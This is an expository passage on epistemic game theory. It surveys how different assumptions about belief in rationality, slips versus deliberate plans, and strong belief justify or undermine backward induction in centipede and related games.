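The result can fail in the three-move game. Suppose Ann continues because she is certain that Bob will continue. Bob was certain that she would stop at once, but also that she would continue at her second move if she ever reached it. Continuing there would be irrational, but he did not expect her to reach that move, so material rationality does not exclude it. When Ann unexpectedly continues, he continues too, hoping for 6 instead of 4. Ann then stops and gets 4. Both players have chosen rationally at each history that play reached.

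To complete the example, suppose that Bob thought Ann would stop because she expected him to stop, and that in the case he imagines, both players expect everyone to stop at every opportunity. Then the players commonly believe at the start that everyone is rational at the histories that are reached, although Bob is mistaken about Ann. Samet shows that if the players' beliefs are also consistent with one another, they must commonly believe in the backward induction outcome. That condition excludes this example, because Ann is certain that Bob is certain of something false.

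Elchanan Ben-Porath (1997) kept the requirement that players be rational at every history, given what they believe there, but assumed common certainty of this only at the start of the game. The following model of the branching game satisfies this assumption.

| State | Ann's strategy | Bob's strategy | State Ann is certain of at the start | State Bob is certain of at the start | What Bob would expect after L |
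|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (L; x; v) | (a; c) | 1 | 2 | y |
| 2 | (R; x; v) | (a; c) | 3 | 2 | y |
| 3 | (R; x; v) | (b; c) | 3 | 3 | x |

At state 1, Ann is certain that Bob will answer L with a, so her best strategy is L followed by x, which gives her 4. Bob is certain that she will choose R. When he sees L, the chain rule does not restrict his new belief, because he had given L probability zero. He becomes certain that she will choose y next, so a is his best choice. Every choice in the table is optimal given the player's beliefs at that history, so everyone is certain at the start that everyone is rational, everyone is certain of that, and so on. But play follows (L, a, x) and ends with payoffs (4, 1).

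In general, Ben-Porath's assumption allows the strategies that survive the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure. The procedure first deletes every weakly dominated strategy, meaning one for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. It then repeatedly deletes strategies that are always worse than some alternative against the strategies that remain. In the branching game, the first step deletes Ann's strategies that choose L and then y, or R and then w, and Bob's strategies that choose d after R. No more strategies can be deleted after that. The possible outcomes are (R, c, v), (L, b) and (L, a, x), so Ann may get 3, 2 or 4.

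Single-deviation tests remain valid in Ben-Porath's setting, and every strategy in the table passes them. But the assumption does not link Bob's certainty at the start that Ann is rational to his belief about her at L. According to Asheim (1999), in *On the Epistemic Foundation for Backward Induction*, if it is common certainty that each player believes in the other's rationality in every subgame, backward induction follows, much as in Aumann's theorem. If they believe in it only for the game as a whole, the result corresponds to Ben-Porath's.

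### Belief that lasts until somebody makes a mistake

Broome and Rabinowicz look for an assumption between these two. They doubt that common belief in rationality would survive every possible move, and that a player who has been irrational will be unaffected by it later. But it seems reasonable to assume that common belief holds at the start and lasts as long as nobody makes an irrational move. They argue that this is enough to justify backward induction in the centipede game.

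The argument works backward by contradiction. At the last decision, a rational player stops. Suppose it were rational to continue at the decision before it. Then continuing would not disturb the common belief in rationality, so the last player would stop, and the player who continued would do worse than by stopping. Continuing there is therefore irrational. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, so the first player should stop.

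The argument also works in the branching game. If L were a rational choice, Bob would have no reason to doubt Ann's rationality after seeing it. He would expect x and choose b, so L would give her 2, less than she can guarantee with R. L is therefore irrational. This conclusion doesn't depend on what Bob would actually believe after L, and it leaves his plan for L open.

In Stalnaker's game, however, the same reasoning gives two consistent answers. If going across is rational for Ann, Bob continues to trust her and also goes across, so she gets 3 instead of 2, which makes going across rational. If it is irrational, Bob may lose trust in her and go down, so she gets 1 instead of 2, which makes going across irrational. Rabinowicz had restricted an earlier version of the argument to games in which backward induction has each player end the game at once. In such games, trust in the later players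 makes continuing unprofitable, but in Stalnaker's game it makes continuing profitable.

### Models without plans for unreached histories

Another response is to leave the disputed choices out of the model. Bonanno uses behavioral models, which Samet introduced in 1996. Each state describes only the moves that the players actually make, so a state where Ann chooses R does not specify what Bob would have done at L. Bonanno then needs only material rationality.

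A player who is about to move has to compare her available actions, so Bonanno gives her beliefs at that moment about what will happen if she takes each one. At the start, Ann considers possible some states where she chooses L and others where she chooses R. She is rational if her actual choice is best according to these beliefs. The model needs no rule for revising beliefs, because it describes only the beliefs that players have when it is their turn.

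Backward induction requires more than rationality in this setting. In Bonanno's characterization, the first mover must also be right about what follows each action. The first mover must believe that the next player is rational and right in the same sense, that the next player believes this about the player after that, and so on. In the branching game, Ann believes that if she chooses L, Bob will be rational and will correctly expect her to choose x. She therefore expects b after L, and c followed by v after R, so she chooses R.

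This avoids any statement about what Bob would do at L when he never gets there, but Ann still needs a belief about what he would think of her after L. If she thought he would treat L as a mistake and expect y, she would expect him to play a, and so she would choose L. Bonanno's assumptions exclude that belief by requiring her to believe that Bob would judge her correctly. They therefore lead to the same prediction about play after the deviation as Halpern's fourth condition, which limits what a surprise can change.

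## Treating an unexpected move as a slip or as a plan

A player who sees a move he had ruled out has to explain it before he can predict what comes next. If Ann surprises Bob, he can treat her move as a slip, assuming that she meant to do something else and will carry out the rest of her plan. Or he can treat it as part of a plan he had not attributed to her. Game theorists associate the slip explanation with backward induction and the plan explanation with forward induction, which is reasoning from past moves to future ones. Neither explanation leads Bob to believe that a player who has made one mistake will probably make another, which is the belief behind the objection to backward induction.

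### A game in which the explanation matters

In the branching game, both explanations lead Bob to expect x if he answers L with a, so he chooses b. The explanations can lead to different predictions only if a rational player's next choice depends on her beliefs. This happens in the four-move game, where Ann and Bob, starting with Ann, take turns choosing whether to stop the game or go on.

| How the game ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
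|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 2 | 0 |
| Bob stops at his first move | 0 | 1 |
| Ann stops at her second move | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops at his second move | 0 | 3 |
| Nobody stops | 4 | 2 |

Each player has two decisions, so (S; G) is the strategy of stopping at the first and going on at the second. By backward induction, both players stop at every decision. Bob stops at his second because he gets 3 instead of 2. Given that, Ann stops at her second to get 1 instead of 0, Bob stops at his first to get 1 instead of 0, and Ann stops at her first to get 2 instead of 0.

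Suppose Ann goes on at her first move. If Bob thinks she slipped and still intends to stop at her next move, going on would give him 0, so he stops and gets 1. If he thinks she did it on purpose, he can infer that she plans to go on again, because only the 4 at the end of the game could make giving up a sure 2 worthwhile. Bob can then go on and stop for 3 after she goes on again.

### Believing in future rationality

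*Backward Induction versus Forward Induction Reasoning* (Perea 2010) models the slip explanation as common belief in future rationality. At every history, each player believes that the others will choose rationally from then on, that they believe the same about their own opponents, and so on. The condition does not restrict players' beliefs about past moves.

The backward dominance procedure finds the strategies that are compatible with this assumption. For each history, it keeps a list of the strategies that can lead there. A strategy is strictly dominated at a history if another strategy, possibly a randomized one, gives the player a higher expected payoff against every combination of opponents' strategies on that history's list. The procedure deletes a dominated strategy from the lists for that history and all earlier ones, but not from the lists for later ones.

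In the four-move game, Ann's strategy (G; S) gives her at most 1, so stopping at once dominates it at the null history. The procedure deletes it there but keeps it at Bob's first decision, because Ann has already gone on by then. It also deletes Bob's (G; G) at every history, since stopping at his last decision gives him 3 and going on gives him 2. In the second round, Ann's (G; G) gives her 0 against Bob's remaining strategies, so the procedure deletes it at her second decision and at every earlier decision. Only Ann's (G; S) is then left at Bob's first decision. Going on against it gives him 0, so in the third round only stopping remains for him there.

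Perea shows that common belief in future rationality leads to the backward induction strategies in games of perfect information without ties. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper reached a similar result in 2009 using a logic of changing beliefs. As Battigalli and De Vito describe this result, a player is "dynamically rational" at a history if her choices from then on fit her current beliefs, even if her earlier moves were irrational. Backward induction follows if the players have common knowledge that everyone believes in dynamic rationality and will keep believing in it as the game proceeds.

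Because this assumption treats past and future moves differently, the order of moves can matter even when nobody sees the earlier move. In an example of Perea's, player 1 has an option that is never worth choosing, and player 2 has a reply that is good only against that option. If player 2 moves first or at the same time as player 1, he must expect player 1 to choose rationally, so he never uses the reply. If player 1 moves first and player 2 doesn't see the move, player 2 may believe player 1 has already slipped, and the reply becomes reasonable. Player 2 has the same information in all three versions, so it is hard to see why the order should affect his choice.

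### Separating plans from behavior

In Aumann's model, a state assigns each player one strategy, which describes both what she plans and what she would do. Such a model cannot describe a slip. Battigalli and De Vito therefore record the two separately. A player's behavior is what she would do at each history. Her type specifies her beliefs at each history about everybody's behavior, including her own, and about the other players' types. Her plan consists of her beliefs about her own behavior. They use the following definitions:

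- A player **plans optimally** if her plan passes the one-deviation test at every history, given her beliefs about the others and the choices she plans to make later. Her beliefs about the others must also not depend on what she does.
- She is **consistent from a history** if she does what she planned there and at every later history.
- She is **rational** if she plans optimally and is consistent from the start.
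- She **believes in continuation consistency** if, at every history, she is certain that the others will do what they plan from then on, even if they haven't done so before.
- She **fully believes** something if she is certain of it at every history.

If Ann plans (S; S) but her behavior in the four-move game is (G; S), her behavior is inconsistent with her plan at the start and consistent with it from Bob's first decision onward. Bob believes this about her when he treats her unexpected move as a slip. In the earlier terms for changing strategies, he makes the minimal change to (S; S) that allows the history he has reached.

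Separating plans from behavior also lets players fully believe that everybody plans optimally, because no move can refute that assumption. Full belief in rationality, by contrast, can be impossible. Suppose stopping at once gave Ann 5, so that nothing could justify going on. If she went on, Bob could no longer believe that she was rational, but he could still believe that she had planned optimally and failed to carry out her plan.

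Battigalli and De Vito prove that, in games of perfect information without relevant ties, every player has the backward induction plan if all players plan optimally and believe in continuation consistency, and there is common full belief in both. If the players are also consistent, they carry out that plan.

### The proof by height

A player is level 1 if she plans optimally and believes in continuation consistency. She is level k + 1 if she is level k and fully believes that everybody else is level k. The proof shows that a level-k player who moves at a history of height k plans the backward induction choices there and at her own later histories, and expects the others to make their backward induction choices.

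At height 1, the claim follows from optimal planning alone. Suppose it holds up to height k, and let h be a history of height k + 1 at which a level-(k + 1) player moves.

1. She is certain at h that the others are level k, whatever moves have led there.
2. She is also certain that they will do what they plan from h onward.
3. By assumption, level-k players plan the backward induction choices at histories of height k or less. She therefore expects the others to make these choices after h.
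4. Her plan passes the one-deviation test. Given what she expects of the others, it must contain the backward induction choices at her own later histories, and then at h too. No other choice is equally good, because there are no relevant ties.

Each decision in the four-move game adds one step.

| Decision | Height | What the player believes at that point | Planned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's second | 1 | nothing about Ann is needed | stop, for 3 instead of 2 |
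| Ann's second | 2 | Bob slipped at his first move but will stop at his second, as planned | stop, for 1 instead of 0 |
| Bob's first | 3 | Ann slipped at her first move but will stop at her second, as planned | stop, for 1 instead of 0 |
| Ann's first | 4 | Bob will stop, as planned | stop, for 2 instead of 0 |

A player at height k needs k − 1 levels of belief about the others, as in Aumann's theorem. But Aumann's assumption is about what Bob knows before the game starts, whereas the assumption here explicitly covers what Bob believes after seeing Ann go on.

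The result depends on Bob being confident that the slip will not happen again. If he assigned probability r to a second slip, going on would be worth 3r to him, so he would go on if r were above 1/3. Battigalli and De Vito acknowledge that a player with these beliefs may "stubbornly neglect the past". If players believe in one another's consistency only at the start of the game, the assumptions allow the same strategies as Ben-Porath's common certainty of rationality at the start.

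The assumptions can hold in every finite game. If the game has a subgame perfect equilibrium without randomization, one type per player is enough. Each type is certain that everyone will follow the equilibrium, and after a surprise it revises that belief only as much as needed to account for the moves so far.

Because Battigalli and De Vito define planning by the one-deviation test, their approach also extends to players whose preferences are not consistent over time.

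### Strong belief in rationality

In 2002, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi formalized the idea that an unexpected move is part of a plan. A player strongly believes something if she is certain of it at every history that does not contradict it. Battigalli and Siniscalchi assume that each player is rational and strongly believes that the others are rational. Each player also strongly believes that the others meet both of these conditions, and so on. A player who sees a surprising move therefore attributes it to the most sophisticated reasoning that could have produced it.

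Both explanations can be turned into elimination procedures that start from the same strategies. The table shows which strategies remain after each round in the four-move game. In this version, a strategy must be sequentially optimal for some beliefs.

| Round | Ann, under either explanation | Bob, if surprises are slips | Bob, if surprises are plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (S; S), (S; G), (G; G) | (S; S), (G; S) | (S; S), (G; S) |
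| 2 | (S; S) | (S; S), (G; S) | (G; S) |
| 3 | (S; S) | (S; S) | (G; S) |

In the first round, (S; G) survives because it is optimal for Ann if she is certain that Bob will go on at his first move and believes he will go on at his second with probability 0.4. Her expected payoff from going on twice is then 1.6, which is less than the 2 she gets by stopping at once but more than the 1 she gets by stopping at her second move. In the second round, Ann expects Bob to stop at his last move, so she plans to stop at both of hers.

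The procedures differ in what Bob can believe in the second round. If Ann's first move was deliberate, only (G; G) is compatible with her being rational, so he expects her to go on again and goes on himself. If it was a slip, she could continue according to any of her three remaining strategies, so both his strategies survive until the third round, when he expects her to stop.

The two explanations give the same outcome. Even if Ann knows that Bob would go on after her first move, she can get only 1 by stopping afterward or 0 by going on again, so she stops immediately and takes the 2. If she did go on, Bob would be wrong about her, since she plans to stop at her second move, but she can't profit from his error.

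Battigalli and Siniscalchi proved that in games of perfect information without relevant ties, common strong belief in rationality always leads to the backward induction outcome, though not always to the backward induction strategies.

Perea compares the two explanations using iterated conditional dominance, a procedure that finds the strategies compatible with common strong belief in rationality. If a strategy is dominated at any history, the procedure deletes it at every history. In the four-move game, it deletes Ann's (G; S) at Bob's first decision because stopping dominates that strategy at the start, so Bob responds to (G; G). Backward dominance, however, keeps (G; S) at Bob's first decision.

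The result of iterated conditional dominance also depends on deleting everything possible in each round. Suppose we delay deleting Ann's (G; S) and first delete Bob's (G; G), then Ann's (G; G). Bob now faces only (G; S) and decides to stop. Ann stops at once in either order, but Bob's strategy changes. Perea explains that the rounds rank strategies from least to most rational, and the players must agree on this ranking for forward induction to work. The order of deletion makes no difference to the result of backward dominance.

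### What Bob has to believe about Ann

Strong belief in rationality can require Bob to attribute odd beliefs to Ann. In the four-move game, (G; G) is a good strategy for her only if she assigns probability at least one half to Bob going on at both of his moves. She must then think it likely that he will accept 2 at the end when he could have 3. So to believe that Ann is rational, Bob has to believe that she doubts his rationality.

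Perea points out that a player who satisfies common strong belief in rationality may have to believe, after a surprise, that an opponent does not satisfy it, whereas under common belief in future rationality, everybody always believes that everybody else satisfies the assumption too. A model of strong belief must therefore include every possible way of thinking, including one in which Ann overestimates Bob's generosity. If the model left this out, Bob could find no rational explanation for Ann's first move, and strong belief would not restrict what he expects next.

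In Battigalli and De Vito's analysis, if Bob treats the move as a slip, he keeps his belief about Ann's plan and concludes that she failed to follow it. If he treats it as deliberate, he still believes that she does what she plans, but revises his belief about the plan. The second response is built into most models of strong belief, because they use one strategy to describe both plan and behavior. Battigalli and De Vito show that it can instead be an explicit assumption. If players have common full belief in consistency, strong belief in optimal planning allows the same strategies as strong belief in rationality.

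If Bob considered both explanations possible from the start, he could compare their probabilities. Suppose he thinks Ann is an optimist, who plans to go on twice, with a small probability m, and that otherwise she slips at her first move with a small probability n. After she goes on, he gives the optimist a probability of about m/(m + n). If a second slip is very unlikely, going on is worth about 3m/(m + n) to him, so he goes on when m is more than half of n. For example, he goes on if m is 1 in 100 and n is 1 in 1,000, and stops if those figures are reversed.

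Treating an unexpected move as a slip, or as part of a plan, is a reasonable approximation when that kind of surprise is much more common than the other. Neither explanation follows from rationality alone. Repeated surprises make the slip explanation harder to believe, because several independent slips are much less likely than one, while a single unusual plan can explain all the surprises.

### When a different person makes the next move

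Forward induction depends on the same person making both moves. Suppose Carl, who has the same payoffs as Ann, makes Ann's second decision in the four-move game. When Ann goes on, she may reveal that she is optimistic about Bob, but this is no evidence that Carl is.

Arieli and Aumann (2013) wrote *The Logic of Backward Induction* to simplify Battigalli and Siniscalchi's theorem, whose formulation and proof they found complex. They also used a weak standard of rationality like the one in Aumann's 1995 theorem, but with certainty in place of knowledge. The journal version (2015) states that in games where each player moves just once, an outcome is consistent with common strong belief in this kind of rationality exactly when it is a backward induction outcome.

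The theorem also covers games in which players move repeatedly, provided that each player's agents (one for each decision, as in Selten's agent normal form) act independently. Players then cannot validly infer anything about later moves from earlier ones. Arieli's earlier paper, *Backward Induction and Common Strong Belief of Rationality*, instead uses strong belief to characterize backward induction without asking what a player would do at a history that her own earlier move has ruled out.

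*Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim and Brunnschweiler, 2022) uses the difference between one person and two to explain when the objection to backward induction applies. Its example is Aumann's three-move centipede game with Bob's payoffs reduced by 1. Ann can stop for (2, 0), then Bob can stop for (1, 3), and then Ann can stop for (4, 2) or continue for (3, 5). After Ann continues, Bob should continue too if he thinks there is at least a 1/3 probability that she will continue again. Ann should continue at the start if she thinks there is at least a 1/3 probability that Bob will continue.

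Bob's beliefs after a surprise can be described by a main belief and a backup belief that he uses if Ann's move contradicts the main one. His main belief could be that Ann will stop at once. His backup belief could give equal probability to three plans: stopping at once, continuing and then stopping, and continuing twice. When she continues, he drops the first plan and gives probability 1/2 to each of the others. Continuing is then worth 3.5 to him and stopping 3.

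If Carl makes the last decision instead, Bob can hold a similar belief only if he thinks Carl is more likely to make a mistake when Ann has made one. Asheim and Brunnschweiler rule this out by requiring Bob's beliefs about different people to be independent, so he learns nothing about one person's behavior from another's. Bob then remains practically certain that Carl will stop, which would give Bob 2, so Bob stops and gets 3.

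Requiring each player's beliefs about different opponents to be independent strengthens the Dekel-Fudenberg procedure. The stronger procedure leaves only the backward induction strategies in every game without relevant ties in which each player moves once. When a player moves more than once, it can leave other strategies too, as in the two-player centipede game. The original procedure can leave outcomes other than the backward induction outcome in both cases. The stronger procedure corresponds to common belief that everyone is rational, considers every strategy of the others possible, and has independent beliefs about different opponents.

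This result shows that the backward induction paradox comes from what others can learn about a player from that player's earlier moves. It does not solve the paradox for a player who moves repeatedly. Under strong belief in rationality, Bob can also learn from Ann's moves, but he stops in this game because a rational Ann would stop at her second decision.

Asheim and Brunnschweiler suggest testing their explanation by having people play both versions of the game, but they know of no experiment that has done so. Dufwenberg and Van Essen found in 2018 that backward induction can fail even when each player moves only once, in games where a player's best choice depended on whether the number of players still to move was odd or even. Asheim and Brunnschweiler regard this as a test of whether people share a common belief in rationality, not of whether their beliefs are independent.

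### Hidden moves and unknown payoffs

The two explanations can lead to different outcomes when players move simultaneously. Recall the game in which Ann can stay out and get 2, or enter, after which she and Bob simultaneously choose C or M. She gets 3 if both choose C, 1 if both choose M, and 0 if they differ. Suppose Bob gets 1 if both choose C, 3 if both choose M, and 0 if they differ.

If Bob thinks Ann entered on purpose, he must conclude that she plans to choose C, because M could never give her more than 1. He therefore chooses C, and Ann, who can predict this, enters and gets 3. If he instead thinks she entered by mistake, he can believe that she planned to stay out and to choose M if she ever had to choose. He then chooses M, and if Ann expects this, she stays out. Treating surprises as slips rules out only Ann's plan to enter and choose M, so she may stay out, or she may enter and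 choose C while Bob chooses either C or M.

Perea conjectured that every outcome allowed by forward induction is also allowed by common belief in future rationality. According to Battigalli and De Vito, one can build on work by Jing Chen and Silvio Micali to prove this for games in which players observe all earlier moves.

For such games, the slip rule becomes backwards rationalizability, which Antonio Penta and Perea developed independently. It keeps a strategy only if the strategy is sequentially optimal for a player who, at every history, expects the others to continue as prescribed by strategies that have survived so far, even if those strategies would never have led to that history. Battigalli and De Vito prove that their assumptions about optimal planning and continuation consistency, together with consistent behavior, allow only backwards rationalizable strategies, and allow all of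 them if the model includes every possible way of thinking.

Perea's version requires only weak sequential optimality. In the four-move game, it therefore leaves Ann with both (S; S) and (S; G).

In *Backward Induction Reasoning beyond Backward Induction*, Catonini and Penta (2022) study games in which players may also be uncertain about one another's payoffs. A slip need not reveal anything about the payoffs of the player who made it, so a player surprised by a move may form any belief about those payoffs.

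In the branching game, suppose Bob does not know whether Ann gets 4 from x and 1 from y at (L, a), or the reverse. She chooses x in the first case and y in the second. If she starts with L, Bob chooses a if he thinks the reversed payoffs have a probability above 1/2, and b if he thinks the probability is lower. After R he chooses c, which is better for him whatever she does next. With either set of payoffs, Ann can therefore choose L if she expects a, or R if she expects b. The prediction is no longer unique because Bob does not know Ann's payoffs, even though each player trusts the other to be rational in the future.

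Catonini and Penta show that backwards rationalizability keeps several properties of backward induction:

- The solution from any history onward is the same as the solution of the game that starts there.
- The order in which one deletes strategies does not matter.
- In games with a fixed end, one can solve the continuation games one at a time, starting with the last. This involves repeatedly deleting strategies that are not optimal for any beliefs about the remaining ones.

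An interim perfect equilibrium requires players to be sequentially optimal and to update by Bayes' rule, given a full description of what they believe about one another's payoffs and beliefs. When everybody knows the payoffs, this is the same as subgame perfect equilibrium. The backwards rationalizable strategies are exactly those that appear in some interim perfect equilibrium under some such description. An analyst can therefore find all these strategies by working backward once, instead of solving a separate equilibrium problem for every possible set of beliefs.

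### Planning for what the other player will infer

In September 2026, Mehmet Mars Seven's *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* proposed another way to use past moves as evidence. In its concept of Historical Equilibrium, players choose complete plans at the start, knowing that the others will use each move to infer the rest of their plan. Each player chooses a baseline probability for every action and an interaction weight between 1 and 2. The weights link the players' choices because the probability that one player continues and then the other does too is multiplied by both weights, and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

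Seven applies this to a three-move centipede game. If Ann stops at once, she gets 2. If Bob stops, Ann gets 0 and Bob gets 3. If Ann stops at her second move, she gets 4 and Bob gets 1. If nobody stops, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 5. Under backward induction, both players again stop at every opportunity.

In one Historical Equilibrium, Ann continues at her first move. Bob's baseline probability of continuing is 2/3, and Ann's baseline probability of continuing again is 1/5. Both players choose a weight of 2, so the probability that both continue is multiplied by 4. This gives 5/15 for Bob stopping, 8/15 for Bob continuing and Ann stopping, and 8/15 for both continuing. After rescaling these to sum to 1, Bob continues with probability 16/21, and Ann then continues with probability 1/2. Her expected payoff is 8/3, more than the 2 she would get by stopping at once. In other equilibria, she stops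 immediately.

Ann's second choice fails the one-deviation test because, once she reaches it, continuing with probability 1/2 gives her 3.5, while stopping gives her 4. Seven instead compares complete plans from the start. If Ann reduced her baseline probability of continuing again to zero, Bob would continue with probability 2/3 instead of 16/21, and she would still expect 8/3. But Bob has already moved by the time she makes this choice, and the only connection between her choice and his is the statistical link that Seven assumes. The result also depends on how strong that link can be. If stopping at her second move gave Ann 200 and continuing gave her 40, even the maximum multiplier of 4 would be too small, and she would stop at once.

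Under strong belief in rationality, Bob instead treats Ann's unexpected move as part of a plan. In the three-move game, he infers that Ann continued because she expected him to continue, and that she will stop when she moves again. He would get 1 by continuing and 3 by stopping, so he stops. Bob will continue only if he thinks Ann might later make a choice that lowers her payoff by 1.

Seven proves that Historical Equilibrium always leads to immediate stopping in centipede games where the payoffs add up to the same total at every ending and backward induction strictly favors stopping throughout. The experiments it cites point in the same direction, with people tending to stop early when the total is constant and cooperating more when it grows as play continues.
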